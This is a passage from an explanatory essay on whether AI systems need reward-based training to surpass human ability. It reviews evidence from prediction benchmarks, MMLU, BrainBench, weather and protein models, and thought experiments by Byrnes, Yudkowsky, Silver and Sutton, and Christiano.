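Yue and colleagues found the same overall pattern in LLaMA-3.1-8B, which comes from another developer, so the pattern does not depend on Qwen's data alone. The model that Uesato and colleagues prompted in 2022 provides even cleaner evidence because it predates the spread of text from reasoning models. With a checker, it already solved most of its grade-school problems. A decisive experiment would pretrain a large model only on human writing from before language models were common, then compare it with an outcome-trained version of itself.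 This would be expensive, and such text is limited.

### Open mathematical problems

Nearly all these tests used questions that people had already answered, so the results cannot show whether a system surpasses people in quality. Open mathematical problems come closer to testing this. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof for problem 728 on a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which concerns when one product of factorials divides another. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. The research organisation Epoch AI also ran AI systems on open Erdős problems in 2026, in a project called FrontierMath Erdős.

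GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle were both trained with reinforcement learning, so outcome-based training can be part of a method that solves open problems. But an open problem may have stayed open because few people tried it, so solving one does not necessarily show that a system can do mathematics that people cannot do in practice. The success also does not show that the training was necessary. Showing that would require giving an equally large base model the same problems, the same proof checker and enough attempts to use as much compute as the training did, and finding that it still failed.

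## Observed performance: breadth of knowledge and scientific prediction

Most comparisons with base models used mathematics and programming, where an answer takes many steps and one mistake can make it wrong. Systems trained only to predict do better on tasks that depend on wide knowledge or on faint patterns in a long record. They already outperform people on some of these tasks, including next-token prediction, the task developers use to pretrain language models.

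### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people read web pages and guess each next token, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models, was right 56% of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, beat every player. Practice hardly helped, as the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, still scored only 26 to 32%.

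The game counts only a player's first choice, whereas a language model gives a probability to every possible token. Researchers usually measure the quality of those probabilities by perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big\{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big\},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for each word, so in another experiment 54 people compared two tokens at a time. One came from the real text and the other from the small language model GPT-2, and the players gave the odds that each was the real one. The researchers estimated from 1,640 such judgements that people have a higher perplexity than GPT-2's smallest version.

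The perplexity result is the weaker of the two. It is based on only 120 places in the text, players could choose among only 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring hard to understand. In the guessing game, some of the gap also came from players' unfamiliarity with tokens, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. But the models' lead was large, and later models are far better predictors than those tested.

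These small models wrote much worse text than their human opponents could. Prediction is harder than imitation because a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how likely every continuation is, including those with names and facts that the writer knew and the predictor doesn't. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do, in which case the experiment partly measured breadth of knowledge. The paper adds that the models could still be poor at planning.

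### Many subjects at once

Exams in many subjects measure breadth more directly. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published the best-known set, MMLU, in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has about 16,000 four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school geography to professional law. The three models below are base models, given five worked examples before each question.

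| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Crowd workers without special training | 34.5% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 85.2% |
| Specialists, each in their own subject (estimate) | 89.8% |

The score in the last row combines experts in all 57 subjects, so no single person could achieve it. If all subjects count equally, a person who scores 89.8% in the subjects they have mastered and 34.5%, like the crowd workers, in the rest would have to master about 10 subjects to match GPT-3, 34 to match Chinchilla and 52 to match Llama. An educated person would probably do better than the crowd workers outside their own field, which lowers these numbers, but no one could master 30 or more subjects.

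Chinchilla is the cleanest of these examples because Google DeepMind trained it before chatbot text had spread across the web. Llama's pretraining text is more recent and probably contains some. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) directly compares the base model with the version trained on human preferences, using the multiple-choice parts of a collection of professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the preference-trained version 74.0%. Training on people's ratings made GPT-4 much easier to use but added almost nothing to its knowledge.

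This agrees with the theory of skill selection, according to which an imitator answers each question as the people who know the subject would. But the evidence comes from exams, which are a limited test of expertise. The four answer options make recall easier, some questions and their answers are on the web, and many MMLU questions are at the level of a college course. Passing a cardiology exam doesn't show that a model could give a cardiologist a useful second opinion.

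Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, is much harder. Nearly a thousand specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, and the organisers accepted only those that leading models had failed to answer. However, the models that now lead on it have all had reinforcement learning, and some of their scores also relied on web search or writing programs. The questions often require many steps of reasoning as well as rare knowledge, so a high score could come from either pretraining or reinforcement learning. Separating the two would require testing the leading models' base versions, which developers seldom release.

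### Joining facts that nobody has joined

A person who knew 30 fields would surely notice connections that specialists miss. In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson showed that such connections exist and that people can find them by reading published work. He called them "undiscovered public knowledge", according to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*. They arise when researchers in two fields are unaware of one another's work.

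Swanson's first case was Raynaud's disease, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Some articles reported that patients with Raynaud's have thicker blood and stickier platelets, the cells that form clots. Nutrition articles reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. In 1986, Swanson compared the titles in the two literatures by hand and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, as *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes. His method uses a shared term $B$ to connect two sets of articles that do not mention each other. If a disease $A$ has a feature $B$, and a substance $C$ changes $B$, then $C$ may treat $A$.

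A controlled trial of 32 patients, published in 1989, partly supported Swanson's hypothesis. Fish oil improved tolerance of cold in people whose Raynaud's had no other cause, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* slightly overstates the evidence when it says that medical experiments verified the hypothesis two years after it was proposed. Swanson later connected magnesium with migraine in the same way.

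Both facts were in print, so the achievement was picking out and connecting these two from all the facts available. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* shows how hard this is for a program. Starting from Raynaud's, the program listed everything connected to it through shared terms and ranked the results by the number of those terms. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, and 1,512th under a more refined statistical measure. For migraine, magnesium ranked 166th and 458th by the same two methods. The paper also says that Swanson did not find these connections by starting from a disease and searching openly for treatments. If so, a person had done much of the selecting before the method began.

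The number of possible connections explains the difficulty. Ten thousand concepts form about 50 million pairs. If one pair in a million is worth pursuing, there are 50 good ones. A judge who accepts all 50, but also 1% of the rest, will pass on about 500,000 bad pairs. To make discoveries this way, a system needs either an extremely reliable filter or cheap experiments.

### Patel's question

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, asked why language models, which have memorised nearly all of human knowledge, hadn't made one new connection that led to a discovery (reprinted in *Dwarkesh's Question*, Marginal Revolution, 2025). He argued that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice that two things cause related symptoms and see a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, had joked in 2023 that the models probably had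 made such connections and nobody had asked for them. By 2025 Cowen was less sure, and he relayed Patel's report that he had not received a good answer.

In *AI Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern replies that models lack anything like a wandering mind. A researcher's brain keeps combining ideas in the shower or on a walk, while a chatbot works only on the question it is given. Gwern proposes a background process that picks random pairs of concepts, uses one model to look for a link between them, and uses another to discard the dull results. Most of the computation would be wasted, so he expects developers to run the process mainly to produce training data for cheaper models. The search alone would not be outcome-based training, but training a model on whichever of its ideas later proved right would be.

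Another explanation is that the models cannot form the necessary concepts. Andy Masley, in *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, thinks they can produce much new knowledge by combining existing concepts, but that their training may prevent them from forming radically new ones. Swanson's discoveries needed no new concepts, so this would not explain why models had failed to make similar discoveries. The experiments on two-hop questions fit this failure better, since models often failed to combine two facts without writing out their reasoning, even when they remembered both.

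Real people are also worse at this than Patel's moderately intelligent person. Millions saw the matching coasts of Africa and South America on maps without thinking of continental drift, and farmers bred animals for thousands of years before anyone worked out natural selection. But none of those people had memorised the whole scientific literature, so the comparison is only a partial answer.

Since Patel first asked his question, machine-generated hypotheses have begun to pass laboratory tests. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a group of language-model agents that read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed treating the disease with ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, a connection much like Swanson's. People ran the experiments, and the drug improved a relevant function of retinal cells in a dish, but nobody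 had yet shown that it helps patients. Robin's models had also received outcome-based training, so the case does not show what pretraining alone can do.

Larger tests have been less encouraging, including one reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang. Expert reviewers had earlier rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers carried out ideas from both groups, spending over 100 hours on each. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The model had been good at writing ideas that sounded new, as one would expect from a system trained on how people describe new ideas.

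Language models may be better at judging research ideas than at generating them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared a system built on GPT-4.1 with human specialists in language processing at predicting which of two research ideas had worked better. The system had been trained on the recorded results of earlier pairs. On 45 difficult pairs, it was right 64.4% of the time, while groups of five specialists were right 48.9% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. With only 45 pairs, the size of the system's lead is very uncertain.

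In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), similar training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, from 20.13% to 77.1%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the first figure probably reflects unusable or lopsided answers more than a lack of knowledge, and the true gain is smaller than it looks. Training on recorded results is not outcome-based, but the starting model had already received further training after pretraining.

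Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, gave models a field's papers up to some date and asked for up to five ideas. Another model then compared these ideas with the papers that followed. Over 624 trials in 52 topics, the small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than GPT-4.1, while the newer Qwen3.5 scored lower. Qwen2.5 made broader forecasts, which are more likely to resemble some later paper, and the researchers could not tell how much of its lead came from this. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can anticipate what people will do, since a connection that no researcher would make for another 20 years would count as a failure.

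### Predicting the results of experiments

BrainBench tests whether a model can tell how an experiment came out, a task between recall and discovery. The benchmark, described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024), uses 200 abstracts from 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* papers. For each, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "decreases" to "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. The task is to pick the real abstract from each pair.

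The 171 human experts chose between two abstracts and rated their confidence. For each model, the researchers counted the abstract on which it had lower perplexity as its choice, rather than asking for an answer in words, so the test uses next-token prediction directly.

| Who chose | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Human experts | 63.4% |
| Experts in the top fifth for knowledge of the topic, by their own rating | 66.2% |
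| Language models, average of 15 | 81.4% |

Every model beat the experts' average. Base models also did better than their chat versions, which is unusual evidence that further training can reduce a useful ability. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because tuning a model for conversation changes the probabilities it assigns to ordinary text. Either way, the high scores don't come from outcome-based training.

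Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the abstracts by comparing how predictable the text was to the models with how easily a standard program could compress it, a common way to detect memorised text. The abstracts did not show the clear signs of memorisation that the Gettysburg Address did. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared online in draft. When the models were given only the sentences that differed between the original and altered abstracts, their scores fell sharply, so they were using the background and methods too, not just relying on odd wording in the altered versions.

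Different items were difficult for models and experts. The correlation in item difficulty was only 0.15 between an average model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. The models probably got their advantage from faint patterns across thousands of papers, more than any neuroscientist has time to read. A follow-up, *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024), supports this explanation. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience writing and nothing else. It scored 63%, the same as the human experts.

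A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), trained models on scientific text written backwards, and these also did very well on BrainBench. A person would find it very hard to learn neuroscience from reversed text alone, so the models probably don't reason about the brain much like a scientist does. That hardly matters for the question of capability, because they still predict which result is real more often than specialists do, without having been rewarded for the consequences of their outputs.

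The advantage is smaller on tests that do not offer a choice between two answers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology reported after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. Background notes selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, but notes the models wrote for themselves often lowered it.

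In SciPredict, the human experts knew much better than the models which of their predictions to trust. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their stated confidence. In BrainBench, by contrast, models were more often right when the two perplexities were further apart. This difference may arise because BrainBench measured confidence from the models' probabilities, while SciPredict relied on the models' own statements, which may be much less informative. SciPredict also included commercial models with extensive outcome-based training, so its results are limited evidence about pretraining alone. For planning experiments, a scientist who can recognise the few safe predictions may be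 more useful than a model with slightly higher average accuracy.

### Weather forecasts

Language models learn about nature from what people have written. A model can also learn directly from measurements, as Cunningham suggested when he imagined a model continuing an astronomer's log. Weather forecasting is the best-developed case. Traditional forecasts come from programs that solve the physical equations for the movement of air and heat, while newer ones come from neural networks that learn from past weather.

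The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs both kinds of model. Its machine-learning model, AIFS, takes a description of the atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the model then uses its prediction as the new starting point and repeats the step until it reaches 15 days. The ensemble version does this many times with small variations to show how uncertain the forecast is.

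A common way to score such an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score. For a quantity whose actual value was $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS} = \mathbb{E}\,|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X-X'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecasts, and lower scores are better. If the temperature turned out to be 12 degrees, a single forecast of 10 scores 2. An ensemble divided equally between 10 and 14 scores 1, because it was uncertain in the right way. The first operational ensemble version of AIFS trained on a form of this score, and the current one uses a related score that compares weather patterns at several scales.

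This training is not outcome-based, since no forecast can alter the recorded temperature $y$. Some weather models come closer to outcome-based training because their developers train them on several steps in a row, so an early error carries into the inputs for later predictions. Google DeepMind's GraphCast was one of the first models trained this way. Even then, the model's predictions affect only its own later inputs, not the weather.

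According to ECMWF, its current ensemble version began operating on 12 May 2026. It was trained first on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, then on more detailed records from 2018 to 2024. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that, for most of the quantities they compared, the previous version's errors several days ahead were typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of the centre's physics-based system. The previous version's rainfall forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to gaining half a day to a day of lead time. Both systems have since been upgraded, so the gap may now be different.

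The machine-learning model still depends on the physics-based one. It is trained on estimates of the whole atmosphere, which the centre makes by combining measurements with physical simulation, and each forecast starts from such an estimate. When the centre tried the earlier version with starting conditions from an upgraded physics system, the forecasts got worse, so the centre had to release a retrained version on the same day as the upgrade. In a February 2026 talk, *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, Ewan Pinnington of the centre described work on forecasting directly from observations, which would remove much of this dependence.

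Hurricane forecasting allows a comparison between AI and human experts. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center study many models before issuing an official forecast of each storm's path and strength. In the 2025 Atlantic season, a Google DeepMind model predicted storms' paths slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, *Forecast Verification Report*, 2026). In the eastern Pacific, it was better from 48 to 120 hours ahead. The forecasters could consult AI models, although some arrived too late for routine use. The official forecasts of wind strength in the Atlantic were as good as the model's or better.

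The model has kept its lead. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Miami television station Local 10, gives figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Up to 6 September 2026, the model's average error in predicting storms' paths was lower than that of the official forecasts and every other publicly available model, across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Franklin told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns in historical records that are too subtle for a person to extract. Cunningham had this in mind, and it has clearly happened in weather forecasting.

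### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding this shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), John Jumper and his colleagues at Google DeepMind describe AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They trained it using the public archive of structures that laboratories had already worked out.

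In a 2020 competition, entrants had to predict protein structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. No biologist can work out a protein's structure to that accuracy by looking at a sequence of several hundred amino acids, so AlphaFold does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, though only on one narrow problem.

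The researchers did not select by results even in the stage of training where the system learned from its own output. They had an early version predict about 350,000 further structures, kept the parts it was confident about, and trained on those together with the real structures. They did not check in the laboratory which predictions were right.

Weather and protein models therefore exceed human level at narrow tasks without outcome-based training. They learned from records of physical phenomena, such as temperatures and protein structures, so the usual doubt about imitation, that the sources had acquired their skill through reward, applies much less here. Human scientists contributed the instruments, the physical simulations behind the weather record and the design of the networks, but the models' lead over earlier methods came from fitting the data.

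### Where measurements run out

Such a model is limited by the record it learns from. The protein archive took about 50 years of laboratory work, and reliable global weather records exist because governments paid for satellites. AIFS locates tropical cyclones better than the physics-based system, but Haiden and Chevallier found that it tends to underestimate their strength. It represents the atmosphere at points about 31 kilometres apart, which blurs the small ring of violent wind around a hurricane's eye. Google DeepMind added measurements of nearly 5,000 past storms to its hurricane model's training data, and that model predicts strength much better. Models have no comparable record to learn from where nobody has taken the measurements, as with a drug that no one has yet given to a patient.

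A forecast also doesn't determine what to do. AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein, but a biologist still has to decide which protein matters in a disease and what experiment would show it. A developer can automate part of that choice by having a model predict the results of a thousand candidate experiments and picking the most promising, but somebody would still have to supply the candidates and specify what counts as promising. The search would also favour candidates whose value the model overestimates, which is most likely for experiments unlike any in its record.

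## Thought experiments: does open-ended discovery need selection by results?

Weather models and AlphaFold learned from records that people had already collected. People also worked out what to measure, and over thousands of years they built the sciences that explain the measurements, with no teacher who knew the answers. No AI experiment has run long enough to show whether a system trained only to predict or imitate could do the same. The debate therefore relies largely on thought experiments, and Steven Byrnes wrote most of the best-known ones.

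### Byrnes's argument

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes starts from the fact that random behaviour accomplishes almost nothing. An AI that runs innovative companies for years, or invents a new scientific paradigm, has found a long series of actions that chance would almost never produce. Byrnes accepts only two explanations for how it found them, consequentialism and imitation. He argues that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people have already done, whereas humanity has gone enormously beyond its starting point. He concludes that a superintelligence would have to be consequentialist. Either someone will add consequentialism to language models or, as he thinks more likely, another kind of AI will overtake them. In both cases he expects a ruthless system unless someone first solves the technical problem of preventing it.

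He also thinks imitation explains nearly everything that language models do well. In a made-up example from *Foom & Doom 2*, a model's chance of correctly answering a difficult proof request is $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after preference training and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten in improvement, or 95%. The last few factors could still be indispensable, because long tasks demand high reliability.

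When a commenter asked Byrnes where he had argued that there were only two explanations, he replied that conventional programming could also do impressive things, but that he knew of no other approach that might plausibly lead to superintelligence. AlphaFold is a counterexample to the general claim. It learns by fitting data about nature. It isn't imitating anyone, because it predicts protein structures that no person could, and it doesn't search for actions that bring about a desired future. Byrnes could fairly answer that people chose AlphaFold's problem and supplied its concepts. His argument is strongest for systems that have to do both for themselves over a long period.

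In February 2026, Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asked Byrnes whether recent coding agents had surprised him. Byrnes said he had never made a firm forecast, but if he had been forced to guess earlier, how much the models can now do would probably have surprised him. He still thinks they struggle more with tasks that are further from anything in their training data. Shapira objected that novelty is not much of a barrier if a model can write almost any program. Byrnes answered that the training data contain so much code that most programs resemble something in them. Someone could use this answer to explain away any success after the fact, so the argument needs a test that specifies in advance what would count as new.

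### The sealed box

Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it after they have run for the equivalent of thousands of years. He asks whether they would have made progress comparable to what people have made since 30,000 BC, and he thinks today's language models could not.

The models would need to store their discoveries, perhaps by writing textbooks and keeping them in the context window, the text a model can read at one time. Byrnes doubts that this would work, because models already struggle with large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything in their training. The alternative is to keep updating their parameters, which requires some way to select which new ideas to train on. If the models train on whatever seems right to them, they become more confident in their mistakes and build later ideas on them. Byrnes concludes that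 the selection has to be grounded in consequentialism to work indefinitely without outside help.

Arithmetic supports Byrnes's worry about mistakes. Suppose one new idea in ten is sound, and the models accept 90% of the sound ideas and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, they keep 90 sound ones and 180 unsound ones, so two-thirds of the new training material is wrong. A second, independent check of the same quality would reduce that share to 31%, and a third check would reduce it to 9%. But a check that repeats the first one's mistakes removes none of the remaining errors, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The models in the box therefore need a source of correction outside their own judgments, such as a proof checker or an experiment. This requirement is weaker than Byrnes's conclusion, because a proof checker has no desires about the future.

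The comparison with history is also somewhat unfair because, as a commenter on Byrnes's next post pointed out, people never lived in a sealed box. Light, sound and touch constantly brought them new data. A virtual world can reveal only what its programmers built into it or what follows from that. Its inhabitants might invent new mathematics, but they could not discover a drug that works in real bodies unless the simulation already contained the relevant biology.

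Another commenter suggested that competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent almost anything if they took careful notes. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which adults from a century before linear algebra existed have to invent it, including matrices, determinants, eigenvectors and the many ideas that connect them. Each works for one hour, leaves notes for the next and gets fired. Byrnes thinks they would fail however many took part, because each would need much more than an hour to learn the existing concepts before adding to them.

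This depends on how much good notes can shorten the learning. Students now learn in one term what mathematicians took decades to develop, so explanation can save a lot of time. But a term is still much longer than an hour, and if the quickest route to the frontier takes 40 hours, a million workers who each have one hour will never reach it.

### Learning without changing the parameters

In March 2026, Byrnes made the example more precise in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion below it. He imagines training a language model only on text from before linear algebra, putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window, and asking it difficult questions that require going beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail.

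Byrnes's reason is the way language models process text. While a model computes one token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones. The model can't understand eigenvectors until it understands matrix multiplication, so the number of layers limits how many unfamiliar ideas it can build on top of one another. After writing a token, it starts again at the bottom layer with parameters that still contain no linear algebra. A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she studies. Byrnes adds that if she sent her finished notes back to her earlier self, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

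A commenter replied that writing removes the limit on the number of steps. Each written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore perform up to a million layer-steps in sequence. If the model writes a clear explanation of a matrix, the internal activity it stores while reading that explanation could serve later steps much as changed parameters would.

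The difficulty is that a token chosen from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas the activity inside the network consists of thousands of numbers. The two-hop experiments showed that written steps help a good deal when a model already knows the separate facts, but they did not show whether such steps are enough when every concept is new. The commenter also conceded that present models are bad at this kind of learning and that pretraining might not produce the mechanisms it requires, though reinforcement learning could. The reply therefore defends language models in general better than it defends models trained only by imitation.

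Others proposed changing the parameters in a different way. In February 2026 Sakana AI described a system in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small parameter update for the language model. Byrnes did not accept this as the kind of learning he meant. He argued that if such a method did succeed, the continual learning would come from the program that updates the parameters, not from imitation. He may be right, but showing that imitation isn't enough does not show that rewards are necessary, because a program can update parameters to predict new text or measurements without rewarding any outcome.

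### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue for training AI with rewards in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect progress from human data to slow, and want agents to learn over long periods from the effects of their actions. They write that an AI trained to imitate human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained the world through spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Moving beyond each way of thinking required people to form hypotheses, run experiments and change their principles when the results contradicted them.

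They also argue that a rater who judges an action without seeing its consequences cannot teach an agent anything the rater doesn't appreciate. To show what experience can add, they cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. But the historical argument supports the need for observations more strongly than the need for rewards. Spectra and measurements of heat radiation showed that Newtonian physics failed, and a system trained to predict those measurements would have run into the same failure.

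Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further than most developers and propose using reinforcement learning to train models to reason from the start, before they learn language. They worry that next-token prediction teaches a model to use correlations in its training text instead of general methods of reasoning. To test this, they asked six models to solve easy problems in two obscure programming languages, with the rules and worked examples in the prompt. The models averaged 29% in Befunge and 12% in the other language. In the other language, OpenAI's o1, which had received extensive reinforcement learning, did far better than the rest, but even with ten examples it sorted lists of five items correctly only 1% of the time.

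These models date from 2024, so we can infer little about current systems from their scores. But the scores do show that, for these models, reading the rules of an unfamiliar language was quite different from using it well, as Byrnes would expect. o1's lead suggests but does not establish that reinforcement learning helped, because OpenAI has not released a version of the same model without it.

The researchers also trained programs to play Go on a small nine-by-nine board. A program trained only on wins won every game against one that imitated games by the top 100 players. It won 66% of its games against a program that first imitated those players and then trained on wins, with a penalty for departing from that imitation. When the penalty was five times stronger, the program trained only on wins won 92%. Han and colleagues expect that, with no penalty and unlimited training, a program trained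 on wins could reach the same strength whether or not it imitated people first. So the experiment shows that staying close to human play made the programs weaker, at least in a game where the rules provide a perfect measure of success.

### Copying the process of invention

A faithful imitator of people would copy how they learn, get stuck, change their minds and invent things, as well as their finished work, so a perfect imitation of a mathematician would go on to invent mathematics. Cole Wyeth, a researcher in AI theory, defended this view in an exchange with Byrnes. He agreed that current models do not learn well enough over long periods, but saw no fundamental reason why better imitation methods could not copy how people learn.

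Byrnes thinks a model can imitate a person called Joe as he is today, and can imitate Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But he thinks it cannot imitate the change from one to the other in a way that would carry over to a subject nobody has yet studied. From the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory, the model would learn category theory and the usual misunderstandings of beginners, but he doubts it would learn how to make sense of something entirely new.

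He also proposed a chess test to Wyeth. AlphaZero, the chess-playing successor to AlphaGo Zero, trains by self-play to a rating of 2500, and an imitator is shown every stage of its improvement up to that point. All training then stops, and the test is whether the imitator can continue the process to 3500. Wyeth agreed that present methods would fail, but thought future imitators could succeed if they had the same access to a game simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero did.

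A small success of this kind may already exist. One commenter under the March post trained a network to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network had seen only runs of 50 choices, but it kept learning usefully up to the 100th choice. The method needs little more than a running count and average for each machine, so imitating it is much simpler than imitating a scientist. Another commenter cited a paper in which an imitator appeared to overtake the game-playing agent it had learned from. After Byrnes questioned the graph, the commenter agreed that it did not show this, because the imitator had probably trained on later, better play by the same agent. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to train the imitator only on play from well before the agent reached its best.

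If Wyeth is right, a system could do open-ended discovery without any outcome-based training by its developers. But it could still select by results as it runs. For example, an imitator that plays millions of games and keeps the strategies that win selects by results, just as the people it imitates do.

Several commenters thought such a system might also keep humane goals, because people invent things while caring about one another. One put the chance of this at over 50% for language models that continue learning, provided developers keep training their character. Byrnes replied that new learning would gradually dilute everything the models had learned from human text. If each century in the box added as much training material as the original pretraining, pretraining would make up a tenth of the total after nine centuries and a hundredth after 99. But if developers reserved a tenth of all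 new material for character training, that share would not shrink. It is unknown whether a tenth would be enough to keep the goals humane, and somebody would have to write that material for situations no human had imagined.

### Predicting people can be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in his 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that learning to imitate people doesn't cap a model at human ability. Predicting a text may require more intelligence than its writer had. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer multiplies 89 by 97 and writes 8,633. A model that reads 8,633 and has to predict the next number must find the factors, which is much harder. If the primes have hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to factor their product.

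More ordinary text also has this property. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to anticipate what the experimenters found, whereas the experimenters could observe it. A person can spend an hour on a verse, but the model must predict each word as it comes. Yudkowsky concludes that next-token prediction continues to reward improvements beyond human level. BrainBench supports this in one narrow case, since models trained on ordinary text predicted neuroscience results better than neuroscientists did.

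Critics who commented on the essay mostly accepted that conclusion but objected to how he reached it. He had written that the task is harder than being a human. They replied that calculating digits of pi has no upper limit of difficulty either, yet nobody expects a calculator to become superintelligent. What a network learns depends on its design, its data and how training proceeds, not only on what a perfect score would require. One reviewer added that by 2024 the question had become partly academic, because developers no longer trained their systems only to predict human text.

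Training on prediction also gives no credit for an idea that doesn't improve predictions of the existing record, however useful the idea might later become. A model trained on old astronomical tables would still benefit from working out better laws of motion, because the laws would help it predict the numbers. Prediction can therefore lead beyond human knowledge wherever the record contains unexplained patterns, but it offers no general reason to invent an entire new field.

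### Decomposition, approval and explanation

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification, one of several methods meant to produce high-quality work without rewarding outcomes. It starts with a person who can answer only easy questions. The person splits a harder question into parts, has copies of a model answer them, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, the person can use the improved model to answer harder questions.

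Suppose each number in a table leads to another, with 1 leading to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 8 and 8 to 2. Someone who can look up only one step at a time wants to know where 1 leads after four steps. They ask one copy of the model where 1 leads after two steps and get 3. They then ask another copy where 3 leads after two steps and get the final answer, 2. Once the model has learned to answer four-step questions by itself, two such answers are enough for eight steps. The length doubles each round, so ten rounds starting from one step reach 1,024 steps, and nobody ever has to divide a question into more than two parts.

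Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the method in 2018 on this task and four other algorithmic puzzles, using a program in place of the person. The models learned to answer the hard questions without being shown the correct answers to them, and the method was at worst modestly slower than training on the correct answers. Nobody selected the models' answers by whether they succeeded. But mistakes can accumulate if nobody checks the look-ups. If each look-up has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, an answer that depends on 1,024 of them will involve at least one mistake 64% of the time.

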